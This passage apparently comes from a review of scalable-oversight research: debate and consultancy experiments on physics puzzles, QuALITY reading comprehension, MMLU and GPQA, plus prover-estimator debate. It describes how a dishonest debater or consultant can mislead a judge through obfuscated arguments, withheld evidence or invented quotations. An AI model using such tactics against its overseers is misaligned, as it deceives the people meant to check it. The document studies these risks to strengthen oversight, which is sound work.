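Barnes and Christiano could change the rules to deal with evasion and ambiguity, but they found no rule that separated obfuscated arguments from honest ones. They attributed the difficulty to how experts know things. A physicist may have learned from hundreds of problems that an argument from energy is usually more reliable than one from forces, and that confidence may be justified even if the physicist has no step-by-step proof that a layperson could check. A machine-learning model learns much of what it knows from data in a similar way, so supervisors would need a way to trust what it has learned. Barnes and Christiano thought more debates between people about icebergs were unlikely to provide one, and that theory or experiments with models would be a better way to study the problem.

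People may also be poor stand-ins for a model trained to lie. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that obfuscated arguments work. They had written several, looked them over and found them convincing enough to move on. Barnes still wanted someone to test whether judges can tell them from honest arguments, but warned that a reassuring result might not mean much, because people don't normally argue this way and may be bad at it, while a model trained to win debates could become very good at it. This risk of false reassurance seems the strongest reason to stop.

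### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical reply that changes what each debater has to do. The prover, Alice, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, states how likely each subclaim is to be true, without having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they break that subclaim down in turn. In the last round, Alice's score depends on how far Bob's probability is from the human verdict. In earlier rounds, it depends on how far Bob's probability is from what his next set of estimates implies. She gains only if she gets the direction of the error right.

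Suppose Alice makes four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob can give each a 75 per cent chance of being true, while saying that one must be false. Whichever she picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only a quarter. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about a sixteenth. Alice earns very little because she can't find a serious mistake in his estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest strategy of Alice's, Bob has a strategy that wins on average with computing power comparable to hers, as long as each round has only a few subclaims.

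The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some honest arguments by doubting many subclaims a little. To rule this out, the argument must be stable. Suppose each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, however the errors are related. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. Overturning the majority takes errors in a quarter of the positive studies, so ρ = 4. A chain of 30 steps that must all be right has ρ = 30, because a single error breaks it.

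Stability also affects how much training the debaters need. The number of debates needed before they get a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about a thousand debates for ρ = 4 and over 24 million for ρ = 30. The honest physics arguments Barnes and Christiano wrote out were long, and an error in any of many steps could undermine them. The new protocol would probably reject arguments like these, which is safe but doesn't help a judge solve the iceberg puzzle.

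The first preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error. People also disagree about how much the result changes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a post from May 2025, had listed a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needed. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) then announced the new protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on the announcement, but said it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. That seems fair, since the protocol protects the judge from false arguments but does not make every true one usable.

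### The puzzles as a testbed

The physics puzzles did best on the criterion that failures should point to a cause. The experimenters understood the physics well enough to identify the false claim and how the liar had protected it, so they could write specific rules to address evasion and ambiguity. Such understanding would be just as useful for testing prover-estimator debate, where a researcher wants to know whether Bob's probability for each subclaim is reasonable and whether the final answer is right.

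Establishing ground truth took more than looking up the answers in a book. The team dropped the slinky question and the underspecified ones, but the remaining questions still left room for argument about what to assume, such as whether to ignore friction. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a "question-definer", who knew no more physics than the judges and could tell the debaters what the wording meant. This person saw neither the debate nor the answer.

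The expertise gap was real, since a screening test ensured that judges found the physics hard, but the team did not measure it in a way that allows comparison. After dropping the planned baselines, the researchers had no lower baseline from which to calculate how much of the gap was recovered. The debaters were capable, but they had to be good at lying as well as at physics, and Irving and Askell had warned that experts may have practice only in telling the truth. The task was realistic in that judges had to reason with unfamiliar concepts, as future supervisors will, but less realistic in that each question had one short, definite answer.

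The worst weakness was that Barnes and colleagues had only a few questions they were really happy with. Judges also couldn't be reused on the same question. Once a judge has learned why the water level stays the same, that puzzle needs a new judge. With so few puzzles, even a long run of successful debates can't show how well a set of rules works on physics questions in general.

AI debaters make it much easier to produce many debates. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of claims about ten scientific and technological topics and collected 507 human judgements, with each person seeing only one debate or consultancy. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy, with a single adviser, brought no improvement. The debate result is far below the 90 per cent that the OpenAI team wanted, but the format was much simpler, with three short statements from each side and no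 cross-examination. Adding cross-examination would be easier now than in 2019, because a researcher can save a copy of a model at any point in a debate.

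## Reading comprehension with limited access to the text

Reading comprehension largely avoids the shortage of good questions that limited the physics debates. Anyone who has just read a short story carefully is an expert on it, so an experimenter can create experts and laypeople by controlling who reads which stories. Each new story also provides new questions.

Most debate experiments of this kind use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers made two quite different testbeds from it, and debate failed in one and succeeded in the other.

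### Writing and checking the questions

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built *QuALITY* to test whether language models could understand a long document as a whole, and didn't intend it for oversight research. At the time, most models could take in only a few hundred words. Most of the texts are science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of free books, and the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. They hired 22 freelance writers, many of whom had studied or taught literature, to read each text in full and write ten questions about it, each with four possible answers.

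Two groups of readers then checked every question. Five people saw the question, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords and five more to choose an answer. Another three or five people read the whole text with no time limit. They answered the question, said whether it had a single best answer, estimated how much of the text a reader would need, and picked the most tempting wrong option.

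Pang and colleagues kept 6,737 of the 7,620 questions. About half of these form a hard subset of questions that most of the skimmers got wrong although the careful readers agreed on an answer. Writers earned a bonus for each hard question. New readers with no time limit answered a sample of the questions, and their majority vote matched the answer key on 93.5 per cent of the sample and 89.1 per cent of the hard questions in it. The best model tested in 2021 scored 55.4 per cent overall.

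These checks provide much of what an oversight experiment needs. The skimmers' mistakes show that a judge in a hurry will struggle. Careful readers agree with each other, which shows that there is an answer to find. The tempting wrong option gives a dishonest debater something plausible to defend. General knowledge also helps little with questions about obscure fiction. When Michael and colleagues asked judges for their estimates before a debate began, 91 per cent were within five points of 50 per cent.

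### Judges with a time limit

The first debate experiments let judges see the story only briefly. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues reduced each question to two options, one right and one wrong. Fourteen freelance writers wrote an argument of up to 500 characters for each option and supported it with one to three short quotations. Writers earned ten cents each time a judge chose a right answer they had argued for and fifty cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

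The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk, each of whom had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw both the quotations and the arguments. Clicking on a quotation took judges to its place in the story. For about half the questions, the wrong option had tempted both the skimmers and the careful readers. On these, judges scored 68.0 per cent with the story alone, 73.3 per cent with the quotations added, and 71.7 per cent with the arguments too. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

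So the quotations helped but the arguments did not. With three judges for each of roughly 1,500 questions, the study was large enough to detect an extra benefit of five points from the arguments. More time would probably not have changed the result, because most judges answered before the 90 seconds ran out, and in a pilot they did about equally well with 60 seconds as with 120. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding too many misleading. Those 21 were as accurate as the other judges.

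One possible explanation was that the two writers worked separately, so neither pointed out what was wrong with the other's case. The group at New York University therefore added a second turn in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hiring ten writers to argue against the existing arguments, again with quotations. They also chose better judges, keeping the top 16 of 32 from a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges answered after the first arguments and again after the counter-arguments, and could abstain. At first, the scoring made answering better than abstaining if a judge was at least 60 per cent sure. The researchers later raised this threshold to 75 per cent because judges had been too confident.

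| Scoring | Stage | Quotations only: right / wrong | With arguments: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer if 60% sure | First answer | 74.8% / 17.1% | 72.8% / 20.4% |
| Answer if 60% sure | Second answer | 74.8% / 17.5% | 72.2% / 20.7% |
| Answer if 75% sure | First answer | 63.3% / 13.7% | 60.6% / 13.3% |
| Answer if 75% sure | Second answer | 66.7% / 13.7% | 64.7% / 13.3% |

Judges abstained on the remaining questions. No difference between the two columns was statistically significant, and most of the small differences went against the arguments. Poor writing was probably not the cause. Two people graded a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments out of ten, and the average was above seven, with higher marks for those defending the correct answer.

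The group remained optimistic about debate after this second failure, but gave up on testing it with a time limit and so little discussion. When each side has one or two plausible arguments, a judge has to read very carefully to see which is misleading, and the time limit prevented that. Judges also had to split their time between the story and the arguments. Judges who could skim the story already got about two thirds of the questions right, so the arguments had to be more useful than a minute spent searching the text.

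### Judges who never see the story

Michael and colleagues hid the story from judges completely. A judge could spend as long as they liked on a debate but saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and software highlighted genuine quotations so that nobody could pass off an invented one. A consultant, who argued alone, got twice as much space. The researchers used only hard questions about the Gutenberg stories that careful readers said required more than a sentence or two of context, because one well-chosen quotation might otherwise have settled the debate.

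The 19 debaters and judges included 12 members of the university's student debate team. Judges could question the debaters and decided when to stop. At the end they stated how likely each answer was to be right, and received the score

score = log₂ p − 0.05 × t

where p is the probability they gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. The first term rewards a judge for reporting their real confidence. A judge who says 50 per cent immediately scores −1, and one who gives the right answer only a 1 per cent chance scores about −6.6.

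Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates between people and in 74 per cent of consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, against 4.0 for consultancies, and showed the judge only 3.5 per cent of the story. Michael and colleagues estimated the ceiling on accuracy at about 92.5 per cent by asking debaters afterwards how good the official answer was. Debate recovered four fifths of the gap between a 50 per cent floor and that ceiling, and consultancy recovered a little over half.

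The judges' scores were less impressive, averaging −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. Judges in consultancies would have scored better on average by always answering 50 per cent. Judges were too often very confident in a wrong answer, which accuracy figures do not show.

The ten-point advantage over consultancy was also uncertain. Detecting a difference of that size reliably takes about 260 judgements per condition, by the sample-size formula given earlier, and Michael and colleagues had 154 debates and 96 consultancies. They began the debates in February 2023 but did not develop the consultancy comparison until June, by which time some participants had changed. The difference barely remained after they allowed for who was judging.

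A larger experiment by Khan and colleagues makes debate's advantage more believable. They replaced the human debaters with language models, chiefly GPT-4-Turbo, which argued for three rounds. To make a debater more persuasive, they had the model write 16 versions of each argument and used a second model, which had not read the story, to pick the most convincing. Their human judges were right in 88 per cent of debates and 78 per cent of consultancies, again a difference of ten points.

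Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, tried an even simpler format. Two copies of Claude 2 each wrote one argument without seeing the other's, because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds. Radhakrishnan then used reinforcement learning to train the debater to convince the judge, and separately trained the judge, also based on Claude 2, to pick the right answer. The judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent. A "blind" judge, which saw only the question and the two answers, stayed at about 67 per cent after training.

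| Experiment | Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Radhakrishnan, after training | Claude 2 | 67% | not reported | 78% | not reported |

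The blind judge's score of 67 per cent shows that the baseline can be high. Debate added about 11 points to it, compared with 28 for GPT-4-Turbo. The choice of questions may partly explain this. Radhakrishnan's training and test sets together contain exactly as many questions as QuALITY's whole development set, which includes magazine articles about the real world. Khan and colleagues used only fiction, and only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly and called unambiguous.

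### Better debaters and better liars

A judge's accuracy is of limited interest if it disappears once debaters become more persuasive. Michael and colleagues found an early hint of how debater skill affects accuracy by also testing GPT-4 as a debater and as a consultant. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised accuracy from 78 to 84 per cent in debate and lowered it from 80 to 74 per cent in consultancy. When GPT-4 defended a wrong answer, judges caught it 87 per cent of the time, but they caught human consultants only 60 per cent of the time. As a debater, GPT-4 often reused quotations.

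Khan and colleagues examined the question more systematically by making 20 debaters of varying skill from four models. They ranked the debaters in a tournament by how often they persuaded the judge, then had each one debate a copy of itself. The judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. But when consultants were more persuasive, the judge was less accurate. Measuring persuasiveness doesn't require an answer key, so developers could in principle train debaters to be persuasive on questions nobody can answer.

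But selecting the best of 16 arguments is a mild form of optimisation, and training might produce tricks that selection misses. Radhakrishnan trained the debater and found no strong relationship between its skill and the judge's accuracy. The first clear improvement from training came a year later in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), which trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on pairs of its own speeches for the same side of a question. The training favoured whichever speech would leave the judge more confident in that side. Judge accuracy rose by four points. Training consultants to persuade the same judge brought no such improvement.

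The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo, a far more capable model than the debater, and its only disadvantage was that it could not read the story. It also needed some training, because the standard version agreed with a consultant 72 per cent of the time even though the consultant was right only half the time.

Arnesen and colleagues also tested a stronger form of consultancy, which they call double consultancy. Two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and the judge reads both, so the setup differs from debate only in lacking rebuttal. Double consultancy closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate, and in the group's earlier one-turn trials it did as well as debate. Much of debate's advantage on QuALITY therefore seems to come from the judge hearing both sides. The main evidence that rebuttal helps is that double consultancy, unlike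 debate, did not improve as the advocates became more persuasive.

### Why the same questions gave opposite results

Michael and colleagues give three reasons why their study succeeded when the time-limited studies had failed. Their debates had no fixed length, so debaters always had to anticipate another reply. Their judges could ask questions, and they could not read the story themselves.

Later results make the first two reasons look less important. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, and model judges did best after only one or two rounds. Radhakrishnan's judge beat the blind judge even when the debates had no rebuttals. The hidden story is therefore most likely the main cause, although none of these experiments gave judges the same debates with and without a story to skim.

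The studies also measured different things, and their results conflict less than their main findings suggest. When judges cannot see the story, those without help are close to guessing, so any useful quotation counts as a gain for debate. Parrish and colleagues gave the quotations to the comparison group too, and measured only what the arguments added.

Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates made up only of quotations, only of arguments, or of both. It was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered its accuracy because they gave the dishonest side more ways to mislead. In both testbeds, the judge benefited from well-chosen passages but not from the prose around them. Khan and colleagues still included arguments in their main experiments because people find them more natural to read and real models use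 them.

### Finding the passage

The most serious objection is that the testbed may mainly measure how well debaters find the right passage. *L-Eval* (2023), a collection of tests for models that read long documents, includes 202 questions from QuALITY. It reports that a few extracted paragraphs are enough to answer most of the dataset's questions, and it adds some new ones that require the whole text. The careful readers who checked QuALITY similarly judged that 81 per cent of the hard questions needed at least a long paragraph or two, but only 26 per cent needed a third of the text or more.

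When a judge can't read the text, part of the oversight problem is getting the relevant passage from someone who may want to hide it. Khan and colleagues read every transcript in which a human judge went wrong. In 74 per cent of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. A consultant could leave out the decisive passage, and the judge couldn't tell an honest consultant with nothing more to show from a dishonest one who was hiding something. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote the missing passage. Poor choice of quotations by the honest debater accounted for 67 per cent of the judges' mistakes in debates.

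QuALITY is therefore a reasonable test of whether debate stops an adviser from hiding evidence. It is a much weaker test of whether debate helps a judge follow difficult reasoning, because once the judge has seen the right passage, there is usually little left to work out. When a few sentences can settle a dispute, debaters also have little room to make obfuscated arguments, which are long chains of reasoning with a hidden flaw. This may be why Michael and colleagues saw no significant problem with such arguments, which had caused trouble in the physics debates.

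The judge can also trust the quotations completely, because software checks each one against the story. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to tell. Some fields have similar checks, such as running a program or citing an experiment. But a model may also know things it learned from many sources in training and cannot trace to any page, and software has no text to check those against.

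### Implied meaning

Some questions about a story have no decisive passage. OpenAI's earlier text debates ran into this problem with questions about implied meaning, where debaters often couldn't say what had convinced them. Barnes traced their views to a mixture of prior expectations about what such a story might be saying and small hints in its style and word choice. Even if a debater could list ten quotations that each weakly supported an answer, the judge would still need to know whether they were independent evidence or repeated one clue. The OpenAI team concluded that debate would not work reliably in such cases.

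QuALITY's filters remove many of these disputes by keeping a question only if careful readers agree on the answer, but some remain. Among the mistaken debate verdicts that Khan and colleagues analysed, 26 per cent involved a right answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and 14 per cent involved one that required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. Stricter filtering would make the answer key more trustworthy but the testbed less like the fuzzy tasks that future supervisors will face, where much of the evidence is also hard to quote or requires inference.

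The answer key is imperfect even after filtering. Debaters in Michael and colleagues' study rated the official answer completely arguable in 10 per cent of cases and more likely wrong than right in another 3 per cent. Judges therefore had to predict the answer the question's writer intended, allowing for any mistakes the writer might have made. This rule is sensible for an experiment, but when a person asks an AI system a real question, there is no writer's intended answer to predict.

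### Judges that could read the story

The length of the stories was an obstacle for models when QuALITY appeared, but by 2024 it no longer was. GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5 per cent of Khan and colleagues' questions correctly when it could read the text, and Arnesen and colleagues used a version of a small model that could take in 262,000 tokens, many times the length of any QuALITY story. Anyone who wanted the answers today would give a capable model the story instead of withholding it and staging a debate.

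An experimenter can still withhold the text, so this does not invalidate the earlier comparisons, but it strengthens Kenton and colleagues' complaint that a judge without the text is only artificially limited. A more natural version would use a body of evidence that no judge has time to read, such as the published research on a scientific question. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for that much material.

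The stories are also freely available online, so a model judge may remember them from its training, as Michael and colleagues warned in 2023. GPT-4-Turbo's score of 48 per cent without help suggests that it could not recall enough to matter, but each new model judge needs the same test. Human judges are unlikely to know science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s, but they remember the stories they have judged, so nobody could judge two questions about the same story. This left Khan and colleagues with only 200 usable questions for people, a milder form of the physics team's shortage, and their main human test used 47.

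### What Khan's team tried first

Before using QuALITY, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 argue both sides of questions from ten public benchmarks, with GPT-4 also as the judge and nothing hidden from it. Debate did worse than simpler single-model methods on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed around common misconceptions. A judge with the same knowledge as the debaters can answer without using the debate, and the transcript may only distract it.

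GPT-4 already scored above 70 per cent on these benchmarks, so the team tried GPQA, the set of very hard science questions on which it scored below 40 per cent. The debaters didn't know enough to make a persuasive case on those questions. The team also tried a capability gap by having GPT-4 debate questions from the exam collection MMLU, with the weaker Claude 2 as judge. Claude 2 did no better with the arguments than when it answered alone, and the team suspected that it wasn't good enough at weighing them.

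Honesty training also caused trouble, because a model defending a wrong answer to an exam question would often concede or point out the error in its own argument. Changing the instructions did not fix this. With a long story, a model could usually find quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer, and it conceded much less often.

Because the researchers tried several settings where debate failed before they found one where it worked, the success on QuALITY is weak evidence of how often debate would help on a task chosen for other reasons. It is better evidence of how debate behaves once it works, for instance as debaters become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues deserve credit for reporting the failures, which lets readers take them into account.

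### The defence of information gaps

Radhakrishnan accepted that a capability gap is closer to the situation supervisors will eventually face, but defended hiding the text because it "plausibly contain[s] similar dynamics" and was more likely to work with the models available in 2023. Hiding the story also let Khan and colleagues use their most capable model as the judge. Weaker judges were easily misled by trivial features of an argument and gave confusing results.

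The claim about similar dynamics is partly right. Whether the judge lacks part of the text or lacks training, an adviser who knows more can leave things out, and an opponent can point out the omission. But a judge who lacks training may not understand what the opponent points out, and no experiment that just hides a story from the judge can test that. Kenton and colleagues later compared the two kinds of gap directly.

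The practical part of the defence has weakened. In 2024 Khan and colleagues recommended returning to capability gaps once a new generation of models appeared, and by 2026 researchers had done so with some success, as in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and the experiment by Carro and colleagues. The older studies are still a reference point, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, cites the negative one-turn result. QuALITY is also still useful for quickly checking a new protocol, since the floor and ceiling are easy to measure and a failure would be informative.

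By late 2023 the New York group was looking for a harder testbed. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a set of slides from that year, Bowman called QuALITY the group's main testbed for debate so far but doubted that much easy improvement was left after the long effort to reach 84 per cent. The group now wanted questions on which intelligent, careful judges with plenty of time and resources would still have to rely on the debaters. Such judges could answer QuALITY questions by reading the story, so the next testbed needed questions that stay difficult even when judges can see all the material.

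## Exam and graduate-level science questions

On exam questions, the judge sees the same question and possible answers as the model and lacks only knowledge of the subject, so researchers don't have to hide anything from the judge. But this knowledge gap depends on who the judge is and which model they supervise, and models have become very good at exams.

### Help from an unreliable assistant

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tested whether existing datasets were suitable for sandwiching. They chose QuALITY, with five minutes for each question, and MMLU, whose questions come mostly from practice exams for school pupils, undergraduates and professionals. Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with a chat assistant, a language model trained with RLHF, and then a different 100 on their own. The assistant received a question only if a participant typed it in. Participants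 could also restart the conversation, which cleared the assistant's earlier answers, and ask again. This helped when they suspected that a confident answer was made up.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, combined vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
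| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model scored highest when it reasoned through each question 20 times and a second model picked the most promising attempt. People using the assistant beat that score by about ten points on both tasks. They beat their own unaided scores by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY, closing 55 and 63 per cent of the gap between unaided people and experts. The MMLU percentage is uncertain because it assumes a committee of experts would score 90 per cent, which is a guess.

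On MMLU, the participants' average confidence rose from 54 to 80 per cent, more than their accuracy did. The combined vote of the participants with the assistant reached the scale's maximum confidence of 99 per cent on 84 of the 100 questions, but it was right on only 81 per cent of those 84. Some participants had accepted plausible but false claims that they could not check. A supervisor who relied on these verdicts would have made many mistakes without warning.

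The trial was also easier than real oversight in one respect, because participants saw the right answer after each question and could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. A supervisor of a superhuman system would not have this feedback. The feedback may not have mattered much here, since accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

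### The two people who did too well

These averages leave out the strongest participant on each task, who did better alone than the model at its best. Bowman and colleagues could not completely rule out cheating, but thought the two were just very good at trivia and speed-reading. Including them would have raised the average unaided score from 57 to 63 per cent on MMLU and from 49 to 57 per cent on QuALITY. It would also have narrowed the gap between the average person and the model's best result on MMLU from eight points to three.

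With only five people, one of them can easily move the average this much. A larger sample would give a steadier average, but it would still include people who outperform the model. Hiring people without specialist training does not guarantee an expertise gap, because the gap depends on the particular judge and model. It also depends on whether the judges work alone. On MMLU, the four remaining participants matched the model's best result without any help once the researchers combined their votes.

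Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the strongest participants also makes it harder to notice people whom the assistant does not help at all.

### Where the gain came from

Participants said that on MMLU they asked the assistant for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, and asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. If these habits produced the gain, they might also help with more capable models.

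Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggested a simpler explanation, that people may just have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. A replication by Bowman's team showed a larger difference, 3.6 against 5.8. The longer conversations may have been about harder questions, so this pattern does not show that questioning the model did any harm.

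A rough calculation shows how much people could gain just by copying the model. Someone who knows the answers to 43 per cent of four-option questions and guesses the rest will score 57 per cent, like the unaided participants. If they copy the model instead of guessing, and it is right on 57 per cent of those questions too, their score rises to 76 per cent, almost exactly what people with the assistant achieved. This estimate is generous, because it assumes that people know what they don't know and that the model is no less accurate on those questions than on the others. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72 per cent, somewhat below the 77 per cent that participants reached. In that task they could ask the assistant for a quotation and search the story for it, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and its success.

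This matters because copying works only while people know things that the model does not. Recchia and colleagues tested oversight without that advantage by giving 192 people questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. Each person got four questions with two possible answers each, and GPT-3.5 had answered three of the four correctly. People read about the techniques that had seemed to help in the earlier trial, and could then discuss the questions with GPT-3.5. Accuracy rose from 55 per cent before the conversation to 71 per cent after it, still below the 75 per cent that people would have scored by always agreeing with the model.

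Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. They did no better overall, but they were right more often on the questions where the model was wrong. In 72 conversations across both groups, the participant reached the right answer although the model had originally got it wrong. In 40 of these, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself or had worked out the answer from several of its replies. A model that lied consistently would be harder to catch in this way.

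### What a layperson can look up

A second experiment by Recchia and colleagues let people use the web. One of its questions asks for the better Lojban translation of the sentence "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differ in only one word, *klaku* in the first and *krixa* in the second. The model chose the first, explaining that *klaku* means to cry and *krixa* means to scream.

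Someone who knows no Lojban can check this with a dictionary, which gives *klaku* as weeping and *krixa* as crying out. At a funeral, the English sentence clearly means weeping. The same person would struggle to check the rest of the model's explanation, such as whether the words around the verb mean "can only" and are in the right order, but those words appear in both options, so they cannot affect the choice. The multiple-choice format reduces a problem about an unfamiliar grammar to looking up two words. Someone who had to approve a translation before using it would need to check all of it.

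One experiment shows how much a search engine can help. In it, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions from four fields. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75 per cent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes on research. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. This half scored 73 per cent and the other half 74. Another ten people, who had the web but no help from a model, also averaged 73 per cent. Two of them scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 freelancers.

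So laypeople with a search engine did nearly as well as the model they were meant to supervise. Seeing the model's answer may even have made some of them do worse. Participants became more confident in that answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, with people growing more confident whenever they found support for any part of the model's explanation.

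### Questions that resist searching

David Rein and colleagues at New York University built GPQA ("graduate-level Google-proof Q&A") in 2023 to be difficult even for people using a search engine. Bowman, who worked on it, presented it that year as the harder benchmark that tests of debate needed. People with PhD-level training in biology, chemistry or physics wrote the questions. These generally depend on difficult concepts and on working knowledge that specialists seldom write down. In organic chemistry, for instance, a layperson can look up what each reagent does but may not know which of two possible reactions will predominate.

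The checking process measured the gap between experts and non-experts. Other specialists in the same field tried each question, and the writer could revise it after the first specialist's comments. Then skilled people from other fields tried it with unrestricted access to the web. The specialists got 65 per cent right. The non-experts got 34 per cent, even though they spent more than half an hour per question on average, and guessing would have scored 25 per cent.

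This gap is wide, but its upper end is uncertain. The specialists' score rises to 74 per cent if one discounts the answers they recognised as clear mistakes after seeing the official solution. In most of the remaining cases, it is hard to tell whether the specialist or the answer key was wrong. The choice of ceiling strongly affects how good a protocol looks. A protocol that raised non-experts from 34 to 60 per cent would recover 84 per cent of the gap if the ceiling is 65 per cent, 65 per cent of it if the ceiling is 74, and only 39 per cent if the ceiling is 100, which assumes that every official answer is right and that a good enough expert could find them all.

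Most later work uses GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions on which the specialists agreed with the answer key and most of the non-experts failed. When experts later checked these questions for another project, they accepted 191 as unambiguous and ready to use, so the Diamond labels seem fairly reliable. But selecting questions that one group of non-experts failed slightly exaggerates the gap between experts and non-experts, because some of that group were just unlucky and the next group will do better.

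### Laypeople and GPQA

The first obstacle to using GPQA was that models knew too little. GPT-4 with a search engine scored 39 per cent in 2023, barely above the non-experts, and Bowman concluded that full demonstrations with AI debaters would have to wait for better models. Khan and colleagues had found the same when they tried it. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* also mentions disappointing results on GPQA and MMLU when weaker models judged the debates and nobody had a source text.

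By 2026, the gap between laypeople and AI models on graduate-level science questions was large enough to be useful for oversight research. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked laypeople and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to answer questions from nine datasets. On GPQA Diamond, individual participants got 38 per cent right, groups voting by majority got 44 per cent, and the model got 68 per cent. Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether people could improve on the model's answers, particularly where it was least confident.

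One kind of help was to show people the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Across all datasets, this raised people's accuracy on low-confidence questions from 28 to 38 per cent, about the same as the model's own score. Accuracy rose by 17 points on questions the model had answered correctly, but by only 5 points on those it had got wrong, a rise too small to distinguish from chance.

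The other kind of help divided each question into about nine smaller ones. The model answered the parts it was confident about, people answered the others, and the model combined the results. This worked fairly well on some datasets, but on GPQA it lowered accuracy by 42 points. Only about 15 of the low-confidence questions came from GPQA, so the size of the drop is unreliable, though its direction is more credible. Dividing a quantum mechanics question into parts does not make the parts easier for someone who has never studied the subject, and a layperson's wrong answer to one part can spoil a solution that the model would otherwise have got right.

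Even perfect knowledge of when to trust people over the model could have corrected the model's answers on only 8.9 per cent of all the questions, where people were right and the model was wrong. The best rule for choosing between their answers, based on how confident each was, raised accuracy from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent. The participants were not domain experts, and Xu and colleagues note that the results for GPQA might be very different with experts.

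These results suggest that showing laypeople a model's reasoning, or giving them parts of the problem, is not enough on questions this hard. None of them come from debate between capable models on GPQA with human judges.

### When models pass the experts

GPQA was useful for sandwiching only briefly. In 2023 the best models scored too close to the non-experts. In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored about 92 per cent on GPQA Diamond, far above the 65 per cent that specialists had scored on the full dataset. Harder successors seem to be following the same course. On Humanity's Last Exam, a more recent collection of expert-level questions, Xu and colleagues found that laypeople scored 12.5 per cent and GPT-5-mini 19.3 per cent, so the model can give a judge little reliable help. Gemini 3 Pro had already reached 37.5 per cent.

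Experts can no longer reliably score a model's work once it outperforms them. An answer key stays useful for longer because its accuracy does not fall as models improve, but its mistakes begin to matter. If the official answers to the seven rejected Diamond questions were all wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 96.5 per cent. Near that level, a higher score may only mean that a model gives the same wrong answers as the key.

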